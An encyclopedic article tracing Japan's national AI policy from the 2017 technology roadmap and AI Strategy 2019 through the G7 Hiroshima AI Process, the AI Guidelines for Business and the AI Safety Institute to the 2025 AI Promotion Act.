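# Japan's national AI strategies, from the 2017 roadmap to the AI Promotion Act and its revision

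## From the 2017 roadmap to AI Strategy 2019

Japan's national AI strategies are government plans for research, education and industry in artificial intelligence, and lately for its regulation. The first dates from March 2017 and was one of the earliest in any country. A broader plan, AI Strategy 2019, followed two years later, and the government updated it in 2021 and 2022. In 2025, the AI Promotion Act gave AI policy a statutory basis.

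Three ministries carry out most of the government's work on AI. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) covers networks and language technology. The Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT) funds basic research and the training of researchers, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) handles applied research and standards. Other ministries, such as those for health, agriculture and transport, oversee fields that use AI. The Cabinet Office coordinates them all. Since 2025 it has done so under an AI Strategy Headquarters chaired by the prime minister, according to slides published by the Foreign Press Center Japan (FPCJ, 2025).

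These bodies have often preferred guidelines and principles that carry no legal penalty (soft law) to statutory duties that the state can enforce (hard law). A timeline by Ichikawa (2025) shows this preference lasting for years: METI issued a report on AI governance in 2021 and guidelines for applying AI principles in 2022, and MIC and METI jointly issued the AI Guidelines for Business in 2024, all before the cabinet sent parliament an AI bill in February 2025. General statutes, such as those on copyright and personal data, applied to AI throughout.

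### The Strategic Council and the three research centres

Japan had tried a large state AI programme before. According to MEXT's official history (2024), the trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Project in 1982. The project trained many researchers, but the technology proved to have limited practical use and the boom ended. Nakamura, a former official of the posts and telecommunications ministry, recalls leading that ministry's project to build a machine-translation telephone at the same time, and says the two ministries competed and sometimes worked against each other.

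Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had this kind of rivalry in mind on 12 April 2016, when he told a meeting of government and business leaders that Japan would set research targets and an industrial roadmap for AI within the fiscal year. He promised a council to write them without the usual divisions between ministries. This became the Strategic Council for AI Technology (some English texts call it the Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council). Its chair was Yuichiro Anzai, an AI researcher and president of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, which funds research. In *人工知能の未来戦略*, a talk on the future of AI strategy, Anzai (2017) listed the founding members as two committee chairs from the business federation Keidanren, the presidents of the universities of Tokyo and Osaka, and the heads of five national research institutes.

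Those five institutes were the council's link to the ministries. Three of them ran AI centres, and the Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council's *人工知能技術戦略* (2017), the Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy itself, divided the labour among them:

- The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), under MIC, worked on language processing, speech translation and brain research.
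- RIKEN, under MEXT, worked on basic algorithms, above all ones that learn accurately from little data.
- The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), under METI, carried such results into industry, for example into the control of robots.

The other two institutes, JST and NEDO, ran and funded projects. According to an article by the director of AIST's centre for Japio, a patent-information organisation, METI opened that centre in May 2015, MEXT followed at RIKEN in 2016, and MIC grouped its older language and brain research together in April 2017. The council therefore had to join up three programmes that the ministries had begun separately. At first, the same three ministries supplied its secretariat.

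### The 2017 strategy and its roadmap

The Strategic Council adopted the strategy on 31 March 2017. It noted that American internet companies had led the recent advance in AI because they held the data, and that Japan trailed the United States and China in research papers. The council saw an opportunity in the next stage, when sensors would spread through factories, hospitals and roads, because Japanese manufacturers already held good data from the shop floor. It also quoted an old complaint that Japan wins in technology and loses in business. Its remedy was to treat AI as a service that becomes useful when someone combines it with data from a particular field.

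The industrialisation roadmap divided this into three phases. In Phase 1, up to about 2020, firms would use AI and data within their own fields. In Phase 2, due to end between 2025 and 2030, AI and data would come into general use across fields. In Phase 3, the fields would connect into a single "ecosystem". The dates referred only to technical feasibility. The council warned that regulation and public acceptance could delay actual use, and that self-driving vehicles might arrive sooner than it expected.

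The council chose priority areas by the urgency of the social problem, the likely economic effect and the contribution it expected from AI. It named productivity; health, medical care and welfare; and mobility, and then added information security as a cross-cutting fourth. Only the first three received a phased roadmap. DataGovHub's *Japan AI Strategy*, a summary from George Washington University, counts four priority areas, whereas the Cabinet Office later spoke of three plus security.

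Mobility shows how the phases were meant to work. In Phase 1, AI would help human drivers by recognising obstacles and predicting danger, while car sharing and telework spread. In Phase 2, fully automated driving would free travel time for work or hobbies. By Phase 3, travel would have value in itself, virtual travel could substitute for physical travel, and new industries would be based on vehicle data. The council hoped to eliminate accidents caused by human error by 2030, but its annex set the more cautious goal of reducing such accidents and ending deaths from them. Each step relied on something outside the vehicle, such as three-dimensional maps, fast networks and traffic control, so the council linked NICT and AIST to an existing Cabinet Office programme on automated driving.

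Within a year the government was asking whether this was enough. In December 2017 it added the Cabinet Office and the health, agriculture and transport ministries to the council's secretariat. In a February 2018 discussion paper, *政策討議（ＡＩ戦略） 論点* (2018), the Cabinet Office compared Japan with its competitors and asked outright whether it could still win in research. Japan produced 2.1 percent of the most-cited 1 percent of AI papers in 2016, against 24.6 percent for the United States and 19.0 percent for China. Only 1.8 percent of Japanese businesses had introduced AI, against 13.3 percent of American ones.

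The shortage of people looked just as serious. The 2017 strategy included a forecast that Japan would lack about 48,000 specialists in AI, big data and connected devices by 2020. Eleven leading universities were then producing roughly 860 master's and 155 doctoral graduates in AI a year. The new courses for working engineers at the universities of Tokyo and Osaka had 67 students in total.

### The copyright amendment of 2018

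One obstacle in the 2017 annex was copyright law, which kept the three centres from sharing data they had collected from the web. The council's workaround was to second researchers to whichever institute held the data.

Parliament removed much of the difficulty in 2018. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since January 2019, lets anyone use a work in any way, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or to let others enjoy them. Data analysis is among the listed examples, so a company may copy texts and images to train a model without permission, even for profit. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner; the usual example is copying a database that its owner sells for analysis. Nor does it apply if the developer intends the model to reproduce the creative expression of the training works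 for people to enjoy. The exception covers only training, so a model's output can still infringe if it copies a protected work.

### Society 5.0 and the Social Principles

The 2017 roadmap was largely an industrial plan. Its wider purpose came from Society 5.0, the vision in the government's 2016 science and technology plan of a society that joins digital and physical systems to solve social problems. It is called 5.0 because it follows the information society, which is counted as the fourth. In such a society, sensors collect data from factories, farms and homes, AI analyses it, and the results return to people as services.

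This was an argument for using AI widely and soon in a country short of workers. If fewer people must look after more elderly patients, farm the same land and inspect ageing bridges, machines have to take over part of the work or help people stay able to work for longer. In the 2017 health roadmap, the Strategic Council pictured a Japan where preventive medicine would allow 80-year-olds to work if they wanted to, easing the labour shortage and holding down welfare spending.

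In March 2019 the government set out the values that should guide all this. The Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* starts from three: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Seven principles follow:

1. AI should serve people and respect their fundamental rights.
2. Everyone should have access to education about it.
3. Users of personal data should protect privacy.
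4. Systems should be secure.
5. Competition should be fair.
6. Decisions should be fair, accountable and transparent.
7. Innovation should continue.

The principles address the state and society at large, and the government left developers and businesses to draw up more specific rules. The principles call for governance through technical measures and industry initiative as well as law. They give people harmed by a biased system no new remedy and leave questions of liability open, assigning responsibility for the consequences of AI to the "appropriate stakeholders", depending on the nature of the problem.

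The preference for soft law also had a strategic motive. In its 2018 paper, the Cabinet Office noted that the G7 and the OECD had begun to discuss rules for AI, and worried that other countries might add binding restrictions that would intimidate developers and disadvantage Japan. It proposed that Japan lead the discussion with non-binding texts. MIC had already started, presenting draft guidelines for AI development to G7 ministers in September 2017 and at the OECD a month later. The council had made the domestic case in the 2017 strategy, which conceded that nobody fully understood why deep learning works but called for thorough testing rather than restrictions on development. That argument depended on systems being tested, but neither the strategy nor the principles required testing.

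### AI Strategy 2019 and its updates

The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *AI Strategy 2019* (2019), adopted on 11 June 2019, opens by admitting that Japan could hardly be called competitive in AI. It also acknowledges that technology alone would not solve the problems of an ageing society. It sets four objectives for Japan: to have, relative to its population, the workforce best suited to the AI era; to lead in applying AI to "real-world" industries such as medicine, farming, logistics and manufacturing; to build technologies that serve a diverse society; and to lead international networks in research and education. It leaves e-commerce and social media, where American and Chinese firms were strongest, for future study.

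The second objective came with a calculation of how fast Japan's productivity would have to grow. An hour of work in Japan produced 47.5 dollars of output in 2017, compared with 72.0 in the United States. To catch up with the leading economies in about ten years, Japan would need nominal productivity growth of more than 6 percent a year.

Education received the firmest numbers, most of them with 2025 as the target date.

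| Group | Target per year | What they should learn |
|---|---|---|
| High school graduates | All, about 1 million | Basic literacy in mathematics, data science and AI |
| University and technical college graduates | All, about 500,000 | Introductory competence, whatever their subject |
| A subset of those graduates | About 250,000 | How to apply AI in their own field |
| Experts | About 2,000, of whom 100 top class | How to create new technology and services |
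| Working adults | About 1 million | Basic and practical skills |

The planners worked backwards to some of these figures. For adults, they took a quarter of Japan's 60 million workers, or 15 million over ten years, and subtracted 5 million new graduates who would have learned the material anyway, which left 1 million a year. To reach the targets, they relied mostly on measures that MEXT already controlled: a compulsory high school course called Information Study I from 2022, plans to put it in the common university entrance examination from 2024, government certification of university courses, and subsidies that favoured universities offering those courses.

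The experts' draft of three months earlier, the Cabinet Office's *「AI戦略」（有識者提案）* (2019), explains the thinking on research and data in detail. The experts wanted to reform the three AI centres and make them the core of a national research network, open up public supercomputers and the academic high-speed network, and work on problems that deep learning handled badly, such as causal inference and learning from incomplete information. They proposed platforms for organisations to exchange data in five fields: health and care, agriculture, infrastructure and disasters, transport and logistics, and smart cities. They also wanted tools to detect errors and bias in the data, and a data verification system that the United States and Europe would recognise. Manufacturing, which had been prominent in 2017, was now among the "other" fields.

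The updates changed the emphasis more than the structure. The Cabinet Office's *新たなＡＩ戦略の策定に向けた検討について* (2021) records that the June 2021 version kept the four objectives and added an "objective zero" before them, which was to protect lives and property in pandemics and large disasters. Covid-19 evidently prompted this addition. AI Strategy 2022, which the Cabinet Office also issued in English, developed the new objective into a call for "Resilient and Responsible AI" and put more weight on the practical use of AI.

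### What the early strategies achieved

By the government's own count, 154 of the 171 measures due in fiscal 2020 were on schedule, or 90 percent, up from 87 percent the year before. The figures come from the Cabinet Office's *「ＡＩ戦略2019」の進捗状況及び「ＡＩ戦略2021」への見直し、並びに新ＡＩ戦略の策定について* (2021), a draft progress report of June 2021. Education (58 of 63) and research (33 of 35) did well. The strategy depended on data from the real economy, but data infrastructure (9 of 12) lagged, as did digital government and support for small firms (6 of 10).

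A measure in this count might be a new curriculum or a set of guidelines, so the 90 percent figure shows that officials met their deadlines but gives little evidence of whether anything improved. The same officials conceded that the effects were not yet fully felt. The follow-ups also came too early to test the 2025 education targets, and the OECD's database of national AI policies lists the strategy as not evaluated.

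*AIによる産業革新研究会 2019年度活動概要*, a report from JSPMI, a non-governmental research institute for the machinery industry, found no clear sign that many Japanese companies were using AI to change their processes or business models. It also relayed criticism that managers did not grasp the importance of data and that firms were too slow to organise themselves to act on it. More courses and research centres alone would not fix these problems.

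Nakamura had doubted the scale of the effort from the start. MEXT's joint project with industry was to cost 10 billion yen, perhaps 100 billion over a decade, and Nakamura thought Google or Apple spent that much in a year. The Fifth Generation project had cost 50 billion yen and failed. But Nakamura was hopeful because RIKEN had appointed a 41-year-old to direct its centre, with a staff in their thirties and forties, and because researchers from rival ministries were at last working on the same project.

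## The Hiroshima AI Process and voluntary guidelines, 2023 to 2024

In its strategies up to 2022, the government had expected AI to reach the public mainly through factories, hospitals and vehicles. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People could use it directly, and by spring 2023 Japanese companies, schools and ministries were deciding whether to allow it. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo. On 11 May, eight days before Japan hosted the G7 summit in Hiroshima, the government held the first meeting of a new AI Strategy Council.

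The new council was an advisory panel of researchers, lawyers and business people led by Yutaka Matsuo, a deep-learning specialist at the University of Tokyo. It was separate from the similarly named Strategic Council of 2016, which had coordinated the ministries' research. The government wanted the new council's advice on AI policy as a whole, including risks. About two weeks later, the council published a provisional list of issues. The risks it named were leaks of confidential or personal data, more sophisticated crime, disinformation, cyberattacks, misuse in schools, copyright infringement and job losses. The council recommended that ministries apply existing laws and guidelines first and consider new rules only where those were insufficient. It also wanted more computing power and data for Japanese developers of generative AI.

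### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit. Their approaches to regulating AI were diverging. The EU was negotiating an AI Act backed by fines, while the White House obtained voluntary promises from American developers that July. As G7 chair, Japan needed a text that both could accept. The Cabinet Office had wanted Japan to take this mediating role since 2018.

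On 30 October 2023, G7 leaders welcomed two voluntary documents for developers of advanced AI, guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct (G7, 2023). On 1 December, digital ministers endorsed a Comprehensive Policy Framework that included the code for developers and principles for everyone who develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the framework the first such policy package that G7 leaders had agreed.

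After Italy took over the G7 presidency in 2024, ministers promised in the Trento Declaration that March to monitor use of the code, and they then asked the OECD to work out how, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). In May 2024, Kishida sought support outside the G7 by launching a Friends Group of countries that back the process. The group had grown to 57 countries and one region by the time of *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), a joint study from the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Brookings Institution by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues.

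After a pilot, the OECD opened its reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that had committed to take part, seven of them Japanese.

### From the code to a published report

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* consists of eleven actions. Under the code, developers should test a system at several points before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. The tests should check, among other things, whether the system can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or with offensive hacking, and whether it can copy itself. Developers should also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of it.

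After release, the developer should watch for vulnerabilities and misuse, share information about incidents, and publish a report on the abilities and limits of every significant new system. Where technically feasible, it should mark AI-generated content so that users can recognise it. The remaining actions concern research, technical standards, data protection and uses of AI for problems such as climate change. Many of the commitments are qualified with the words "as appropriate". The code has no numerical threshold for an "advanced" system. It describes systems that pose substantial risks to safety as "not acceptable", but no authority decides which systems those are.

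Action 1 of the code, the commitment to test systems before release, shows how the reporting works. The OECD turned it into several questions, one of which is how an organisation tests whether a system is fit to move beyond development. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers that the company uses red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them and had access to versions of the model for several months. The answer doesn't include their findings, but links to a longer document on the model that does.

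Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence, which directs the reader to a section of the company's website. Most of its other answers do the same. Both submissions are valid because the OECD publishes reports in full without reviewing or verifying them. The OECD also states that taking part does not certify compliance with the code.

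### Who reports, and what the reports are worth

The OECD lists 25 reports for 2025 and 35 for 2026 up to 19 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, as did Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT and Rakuten. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer is on the list. France had no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, many from small firms, after the OECD launched a simpler version of the framework in Paris in May. More than 50 organisations pledged to use that version, according to the OECD (2026), but only about 20 had a report on the list by mid-November. Amazon and SoftBank, which reported in 2025, and the French developer Mistral AI had not reported since pledging. The OECD accepts reports continuously and will include those it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

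Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports and surveyed 110 people who work on AI. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten also covered particular models, and one focused on specific models. Because of these differences, a customer could not easily compare two suppliers. Most organisations did not separate what they already did from what they planned. They described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, partly because many of the questions asked whether an organisation did something, not how. The largest developers had the most to report but often gave less detail in their reports, relying on links to their own publications.

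The exercise had some value for the participants. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises an analysis of the first 20 reports, several participants said that writing the report had clarified who was responsible for what and had made their technical, legal and executive teams talk to each other. They strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would punish honesty and deter others. That fear is reasonable under a voluntary scheme, but without some comparison, companies gain little from being more careful than others.

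The version launched in 2026 combines tick-box answers with free text, so responses can be counted, though they are still organisations' own accounts of their practices. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* covers the first 31 reports under this version, 26 of them from organisations that build or deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessing the tools, data and connected systems an agent can use as well as the model itself.

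Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, call the framework voluntary, self-attested and unverified. Their study of public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies suggests what firms omit when they choose what to disclose. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample left out several leading unlisted developers.

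The best argument for the process is that it lets countries with different laws share one standard. Inflection AI, an American developer, made this argument in its October 2023 endorsement, *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, saying the code would extend the promises made at the White House beyond the United States. Ségerie and Salter develop the argument in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026), using a comparison by the French safety organisation CeSIA. They found that 80 percent of the questions in the 2026 version concern matters that EU rules also cover, so a company can reuse evidence it has prepared for European regulators and publish it in a form useful to readers elsewhere. But only 58 percent of those overlapping questions, or a little under half of the total, had strong or partial alignment with the EU requirements.

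Influence may also run the other way, from EU law to the voluntary reports. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that the first reports emphasised EU legislation as a guide to how companies govern AI. Some of the practices in the reports may therefore exist because a binding law required them or soon would.

A voluntary code cannot make a developer take part, give inspectors access to a model or stop a dangerous release. The G7 acknowledged these limits, asking organisations to follow the code's actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Japan had no AI law in 2023 and had yet to decide what its more enduring approach would be.

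### The AI Guidelines for Business

In Japan, MIC and METI replaced their separate AI guidance on 19 April 2024 with the joint AI Guidelines for Business, which are also voluntary. The guidelines divide companies into developers, which build models or systems; providers, which put them into products or services; and users, which rely on those products or services in their business. A company can have more than one role, and the guidelines do not cover people who use AI outside business.

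Under the voluntary guidelines, AI developers, providers and users should all respect human dignity, keep systems safe and secure, avoid unfair bias, protect privacy, explain what they are doing and take responsibility for it. How they do so depends on their role. A developer should use suitable training data and test the model, a provider should tell customers about the system's limits, and a user should stay within the intended use and check the output. Developers of the most advanced systems should also follow the Hiroshima code. There is no penalty for failing to follow the guidelines or the code, although existing laws may apply to the same conduct.

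The ministries have revised the text about once a year, releasing version 1.01 in November 2024, version 1.1 in March 2025 and version 1.2 in March 2026. The latest version added definitions of AI agents and of physical AI, meaning systems such as robots that sense their surroundings, make decisions and act physically. It warned of unintended actions and new openings for attackers, and recommended human checks and minimal permissions. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026), a news report on an expert meeting at MIC on 30 October, officials themselves considered these additions basic and poorly organised. The guidelines called for human oversight of agents, for example, but did not specify who should provide it.

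The update planned for late March 2027 is meant to fix this. The October draft, which is still open to change, divides the work on agents as follows:

| Measure | Developer | Provider | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal permissions | Limits the data the model can consult | Limits access to tools and other software | Checks regularly that the agent stays within its permissions |
| Stopping abnormal behaviour | Builds in an automatic cut-off | Monitors the whole service | Sets out what staff do when something goes wrong |
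| Human approval | Designs the model to allow for it | Supplies the function, such as a request in a chat window | Decides who approves what |

For physical AI, the draft lists emergency stop buttons, trials in simulation and safety devices that work independently of the software. A separate working group is revising the list of AI risks in the annex. 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026) reported that the group met three times between August and October 2026. Officials withheld their papers each time, although the group's rules make publication the norm, according to the same report.

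Some companies do use the guidelines. LY Corporation, which runs the LINE messaging service and Yahoo! JAPAN, consults them when it turns general principles into internal rules. A trade association for cloud services drew on them for a certification scheme in which a third party checks what providers disclose about generative AI, including whether they train on customers' data. In a late 2025 survey, 81 percent of respondents knew of the guidelines and 46 percent used them, up from 79 and 40 percent a year earlier. The respondents belonged to five industry bodies, including the Japan Deep Learning Association, so the figures for Japanese business as a whole are probably lower. The 2027 draft could widen the gap, because regular log checks and escalation procedures are easier for a large IT department than for a small firm or a town hall.

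### The AI Safety Institute

Both the code and the guidelines depend on testing, and in 2023 the Japanese government had no body specialising in testing advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced safety institutes that November, and Kishida promised a Japanese one in December. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) opened on 14 February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under METI, with Akiko Murakami as its director. Ten ministries and agencies took part, together with research bodies including NICT, RIKEN and AIST, the hosts of the three AI centres of 2017.

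AISI's job was to study methods and standards for evaluating AI, write guidance and work with its foreign counterparts. In September 2024 it published one guide on what to examine when evaluating an AI system's safety and another on red-teaming. It also came to share the secretariat for the AI Guidelines for Business with the two ministries. AISI had no regulatory powers, so it could test a company's model only if the company agreed, and it could not delay a release or fine anyone. OpenAI's 2025 report listed the American and British institutes and two private laboratories as outside testers, but not AISI. Proposals to give AISI a larger role came in 2026.

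### The ruling party's proposal for binding duties

Two days after AISI opened, a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) published an outline for a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI". The law would have applied only to developers that the government designated based on the scale and purpose of their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others build products on. The outline set no numerical threshold.

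Designated developers would have had seven duties:

- test for safety in high-risk areas, with their own staff or outsiders;
- share information about risks with the government and other companies;
- protect unreleased model weights;
- let third parties find and report vulnerabilities;
- tell users when content is AI-generated;
- publish a model's abilities and limits;
- give priority to research on risks to society.

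Almost all of this was already in the Hiroshima code, but the government would have been able to enforce it. Industry would have written the detailed standards, but developers would have had to report regularly on whether they met them. The government could have demanded information, inspected premises and ordered corrections, with surcharges or criminal penalties for violations.

The main backers were Masaaki Taira, who led the LDP's project team on AI, and Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawyer and the team's secretary-general. They could point to the EU's AI Act, then close to adoption, and to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the American government. As the EU and the United States moved towards binding requirements for these developers, Japan risked being the only one of the three to rely entirely on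 voluntary commitments.

The outline departed from the policy in METI's 2021 report on AI governance, which had found binding rules across all sectors unnecessary for the time being. Much of industry also preferred guidelines, which ministries can revise every year, and worried that early duties would burden Japanese developers who were still trying to catch up. The outline partly met this objection by covering only a few companies, but the most likely candidates were American, so a Japanese regulator would have had to enforce its orders abroad.

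The outline never became a bill. The AI Strategy Council began considering legislation in May 2024, and a study group under it began work that August. Its interim report of February 2025 favoured voluntary measures and a law without penalties.

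## The AI Promotion Act and the first basic plan, 2025

The government justified the AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) on the grounds that Japan lagged in developing and using AI and that much of the public feared the risks. The Cabinet Office set out the evidence in a one-page summary of the bill. The summary cited Stanford University's AI Index, which put private investment in AI in 2023 at about 67.2 billion dollars in the United States, 7.8 billion in China, 3.8 billion in Britain and 0.7 billion in Japan, which ranked twelfth. It took its figures on AI use from MIC's 2024 white paper and those on public attitudes from a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG.

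| Share of respondents | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals who use generative AI | 9% | 46% | 35% | 56% |
| Companies that use generative AI in their work | 47% | 85% | 73% | 84% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 39% | 74% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 65% | 56% |

Japan was less keen on regulation than the four-country table makes it look. KPMG surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries, and Japan's 77 percent was around the middle. Only 13 percent of Japanese respondents trusted existing rules, the lowest share in any of the countries. That distrust might have been a reason to write stricter rules, but the government's advisers recommended relying mainly on existing ones.

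### The February 2025 interim report

Matsuo chaired the study group on legislation, with AISI's director, Murakami, as deputy. The group heard from Google, Microsoft and Meta as well as Japanese companies, academics and the city of Kobe. When it presented a draft on 26 December 2024, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told the government to bring a bill to parliament promptly, as The Japan Times (2024) reported. The council secretariat counted 4,557 comments in the public consultation that followed, 93 percent of them from individuals.

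In *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the interim report of 4 February, the AI Strategy Council and its study group weighed hard law against soft law. Penalties allow the state to compel compliance, but rules that restrict people's rights have to be precise, so they take time to draft and are slow to change. Guidelines are quicker to revise but depend on companies' willingness to follow them. The advisers also thought companies in Japan took legal compliance so seriously that a new rule might deter them from research and services it did not forbid. They therefore wanted statutory regulation only where voluntary efforts were unlikely to work.

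Existing law already covered many of the risks of AI. The advisers cited real cases in which people had used AI to write a computer virus, put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos and swindle victims with an invented woman, all of which were crimes under the Criminal Code. Vehicle-safety and product-liability law would apply to a self-driving car that malfunctioned. The advisers listed the main laws for each type of risk. They wrote "none" for the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, and proposed no specific rule for it. They left AI-assisted weapons development and cyberattacks to the security ministries for further study.

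The advisers argued that a new law was still necessary to give one central body authority over AI policy and to let the government ask companies for information. They said the law should also cover foreign companies, since those companies supplied much of the generative AI used in Japan. They expected a statutory duty to have some effect even without a penalty.

A year earlier, the LDP's working group had wanted binding duties for the largest developers. In *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, a paper for the American think tank CSIS, Hiroki Habuka attributes the change to President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order in January 2025 and the LDP's loss of its majority in the October 2024 election, which made ambitious legislation hard to pass. Taira, who had backed the 2024 proposal, was now digital minister. According to the Cabinet Office's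 minutes of the meeting on the final report, he called the aim of making Japan the world's most "AI-friendly" country unshakeable.

### Passage through parliament

The cabinet approved the bill on 28 February. The lower house's Cabinet Committee passed it on 18 April with the votes of the LDP, its partner Komeito, and the opposition Constitutional Democratic Party and Japan Innovation Party. The Communists and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing party, voted against it.

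Tetsuya Shiokawa of the Japanese Communist Party called for a ban on all military use of AI, according to *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025) in Japan Press Weekly, an outlet close to the party. He pointed to the bill's statement that AI matters for national security, and to joint Japanese-American research on AI for unmanned aircraft that would fly alongside fighter jets. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, replied that the government had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons, but he did not offer a ban on all military use.

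The upper house passed the bill on 28 May. The same four parties and the Democratic Party for the People supported it, according to The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). The government promulgated the Act on 4 June and brought most of it into force that day. The chapters on the AI Basic Plan and the AI Strategy Headquarters took effect on 1 September, the date from which the Cabinet Office considers the Act fully in force.

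Committees in both houses also adopted supplementary resolutions, which are political requests to the government and do not change the law. The lower house committee's resolution had 15 items and the upper house committee's had 20. Both committees asked for action against deepfake pornography, support for Japanese-language models and research on aligning AI with human values. The upper house committee also raised concerns about jobs and the effects of data centres on their neighbours.

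On enforcement, the committees wanted officials to do two things that are hard to combine: avoid imposing excessive burdens or disclosure on companies they investigate, and work out effective measures against companies that ignore their advice. The lower house committee wanted these measures only for matters that could create serious risks, while the upper house committee explicitly included foreign companies. The law has no penalties, but both committees wanted the government to consider regulation graded by risk if existing laws and guidelines could not handle new risks.

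### What the Act provides

Japan's "basic laws", such as those on education and disaster management, set principles and assign responsibilities for a field, and leave detailed rules to other statutes. Although the Act does not have "basic" in its title, it works in the same way, as Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer who sat on the study group, explains in *AI新法を読み解く* (2025), a guide to the bill. Under Article 10 the government is to take the legislative and financial measures needed to carry out its AI policy, so further laws can build on this one.

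The Act has 28 articles and is available in English as Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025). Its purpose is to improve citizens' lives and develop the economy. The principles in Article 3 are to keep the ability to develop AI in Japan, make Japanese industry more competitive, promote AI at every stage from basic research to daily use, and take a leading role in international cooperation. The article also lists crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement as possible results of misuse, and requires transparency and other measures to prevent them.

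The Act's duties differ in strength. The national government must make and carry out AI policy and promote the use of AI in its own offices, and local governments must make policies suited to their areas. Universities and research institutes are to try to conduct research, spread the results and train specialists, while the national government must respect researchers' independence. Businesses are to try to use AI actively, but they "must cooperate" with government measures. Citizens are to try to learn about AI and cooperate with those measures.

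Articles 11 to 17 contain the "basic measures", all of them tasks for the national government:

- Article 11: support research and help move its results into practice.
- Article 12: expand computing facilities and data sets, and open them to researchers and businesses.
- Article 13: issue guidelines that follow international norms.
- Article 14: train and retain specialists.
- Article 15: teach the public about AI.
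- Article 16: study AI trends and cases of harm, and advise those involved.
- Article 17: cooperate with other countries and help write international rules.

Under Article 18, the government must combine such measures in an AI Basic Plan. The AI Strategy Headquarters drafts the plan, the cabinet approves it and the prime minister publishes it. Articles 19 to 28 establish the Headquarters. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and every other minister is a member. It can request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public agencies. It can also ask anyone else for help if it finds this "particularly necessary".

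A supplementary provision requires the government to review the Act in light of international trends and social change, and to act on the results if necessary, but it sets no date for the review. Fukuoka contrasts this with Japan's personal data law, which the government reviews every three years.

### Article 16 in a hypothetical case

Article 16 instructs the state to analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use of AI infringes people's rights. If a company sold employers an AI service that ranked job applicants and consistently marked down people with disabilities, officials could interview rejected applicants, study the company's published material and ask how it had trained and tested the service. They would then consider countermeasures and give the company guidance or advice, which might include recommending new tests and a human check on every rejection. They could also share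 their findings with employers and other developers.

Article 7 requires companies to cooperate. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes this as only a duty to "endeavor to cooperate". In the Act's text, however, "endeavor" applies to using AI actively, and companies "must" cooperate.

If the company refused, it would breach that duty, but the Act sets no fine and does not empower officials to search the company's offices, order changes or suspend the service. They would have to use another law. For biased hiring, the advisers' list of existing laws includes those on employment, disability discrimination and personal data, as well as the Civil Code, under which an applicant might sue. Each of these requires proof of what went wrong, and the company may hold most of the evidence.

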